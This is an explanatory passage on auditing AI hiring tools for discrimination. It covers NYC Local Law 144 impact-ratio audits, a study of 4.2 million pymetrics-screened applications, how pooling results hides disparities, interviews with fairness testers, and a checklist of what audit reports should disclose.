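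Even realistic test data can give a misleading impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects everyone with at least five years of experience, and 60% of real male applicants but only 42% of real female applicants have that much. The impact ratio for women is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. If an auditor instead submits each résumé in a set under both a man's name and a woman's name, the two groups have identical experience and the ratio is 1.00. The matched test correctly shows that the tool ignores names, but it can't detect the disparity because matching removes the difference in experience that produces it.

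Historical data also have problems. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published under the law by early November 2024. They found missing demographic data, unclear pooling of results and problematic uses of test data. Most of the audits did not suggest a violation of the four-fifths rule, but when the researchers allowed for the missing data, they found that many of the tools could have violated it.

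An example in the city's rule shows how easily missing demographic data could change the impact ratio. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84. A note adds that the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If just 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and none were white, the ratio would fall to just under 0.80.

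The city does not let auditors fill such gaps by inferring people's race or sex. Local Law 144 also does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws may. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective".

### Four million real applications

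*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real outcomes. It uses records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants had played online games made by pymetrics, a company that sells hiring software. The games measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks.

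For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Employers were likely to reject the others without a person considering them.

Pooled across all positions, the results looked acceptable. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, because the American guidelines apply to individual jobs. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if it met two conditions:

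- the group's impact ratio was below 0.8;
- the difference between the two selection rates was statistically significant.

For the significance test, let s₁ and s₂ be the selection rates of the most successful group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ their numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups together. The test statistic is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

and it has to be at least 1.96. Since they tested hundreds of positions, they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

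| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Extra recommendations at the top group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 10.6% | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian applicants | 5.3% | 14.7% | 29,320 |

Without the correction for multiple tests, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would be 17.6%.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out when results are pooled across jobs. Pooling can also hide a disparity when every job favours the same group. The numbers in this example are again invented.

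| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to get | 80 of 100 (80%) | 225 of 300 (75%) | 0.94 |
| Hard to get | 120 of 300 (40%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.63 |
| Both together | 200 of 400 (50%) | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | 1.00 |

White applicants do better in each job, but pooling the data makes Black applicants the most successful group, with a ratio of 1.00, because more of them applied for the easy job. In the hard job, z is 2.7, so it meets both conditions for adverse impact. New York's rules would allow an audit to report only the bottom row, since companies can pool data even if they hire for different kinds of positions.

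This study's applicants were real, so nobody had to decide whether they were plausible or estimate how common they were, as a generated test would require. A test that only flipped race would have found nothing, because the models used gameplay data and did not take race as an input.

The study can't show why the gaps arose. Perhaps the current employees who served as examples came mostly from one group and played in ways more common in that group. The applicants for some jobs may have differed in relevant skills, or the games may have measured something with little bearing on the work. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they had no independent measure of the applicants' quality or of how well the models predicted success.

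For the same reason, the results don't establish that any employer broke the law. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They also didn't know how hiring managers used the recommendations.

Missing data add further uncertainty, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and the analysis left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact. They probably did undercount the people affected, but their rates could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differ from those who didn't.

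Real outcomes and synthetic tests can make up for each other's weaknesses. In another part of the study, pymetrics ran 939 of the real applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. An auditor with this kind of access could start with a position whose outcomes show adverse impact, then change one gameplay measure at a time in its real applicants' data to find which inputs produce the disparity. The employer would then have to show that those inputs matter for the job.

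### What testers do in practice

Few development teams work this systematically. In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people at a large South American software company in June and July 2024. The interviewees came from four projects: a sign language translator, predictive models for the energy industry, an educational tool based on language models, and a facial recognition system.

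Most of the testing was improvised. Teams checked whether their data represented different groups, tried unusual inputs, and adjusted the models after user feedback. Data scientists and programmers did much of this work, with little involvement from professional testers. Some teams relied on general measures such as accuracy, although one participant warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced.

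Several interview participants described making artificial test or training cases. One team altered people's shirts, positions and hands in images, and others used generative models to add kinds of people missing from their data. De Souza Santos and colleagues note in their literature review that changing a sensitive attribute can produce unrealistic tests and false positives. But the practices they found in the interviews include no specific check on whether the artificial cases were realistic.

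The participants' main complaints were more basic. They lacked suitable tools, clear measures, colleagues with relevant experience and data on underrepresented groups. Deadlines also cut testing short. Some admitted they had not thoroughly tested how their models responded to extreme changes in the data, such as large differences in lighting. This is a reason to keep some strange inputs in a test, provided the team reports them separately.

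The study covers only one company, and its interviews lasted 15 to 25 minutes. None of the four projects was described as a system for approving loans or choosing job applicants, so teams that build such systems may work differently. Still, a test that requires a causal model, a generator and a panel of reviewers is unlikely to suit a team that struggles to find time for any testing. Such a team could begin by testing with real records, correcting obvious contradictions in their flipped counterparts, and reading a random sample of the flagged pairs.

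### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a finding of discrimination only if they know how the tester produced it. A report should include:

- **The claim.** Say whether the evidence is about dependence, worse treatment or unlawfulness. If it is about unlawfulness, name the statute and the comparison it requires.
- **The system.** Give the model's version and settings, the cut-off for a favourable decision, any prompt, and what people do with the output.
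- **The base cases.** Say whether they are real, sampled at random or found by a search, and which period and population they represent.
- **The counterparts.** List every entry that changes along with the protected attribute, and give the reason. If a change is open to dispute, report the results with and without it.
- **The constraints.** State each rule, how many cases it removed and from which groups. Report unusual but possible people separately instead of deleting them.
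- **The counts.** Give the number of cases generated, the number that were plausible and the number of discriminatory pairs at each stage. Say how many are near-copies of one another.
- **The rates.** Give the rate before and after weighting, the source of the weights and the margin of error. Show which group was worse off, and include results for small groups.
- **Ordinary inconsistency.** For a model whose answers vary, say how often the decision changed when the tester ran the same input twice.
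- **The cues.** For a language model, list the names or other signals, say whether the model connected them with the intended group, and show whether different cues agreed.
- **Outcomes in use.** If they are available, report them for each job or product separately, along with the number of people whose group is unknown.
- **Possible justifications.** Say which inputs produced the difference, whether they are relevant to the decision, and which less discriminatory alternatives the tester tried.
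- **The pairs themselves.** Publish them where privacy allows, or at least a random sample, so that other people can check whether the applicants could exist and run the test again.
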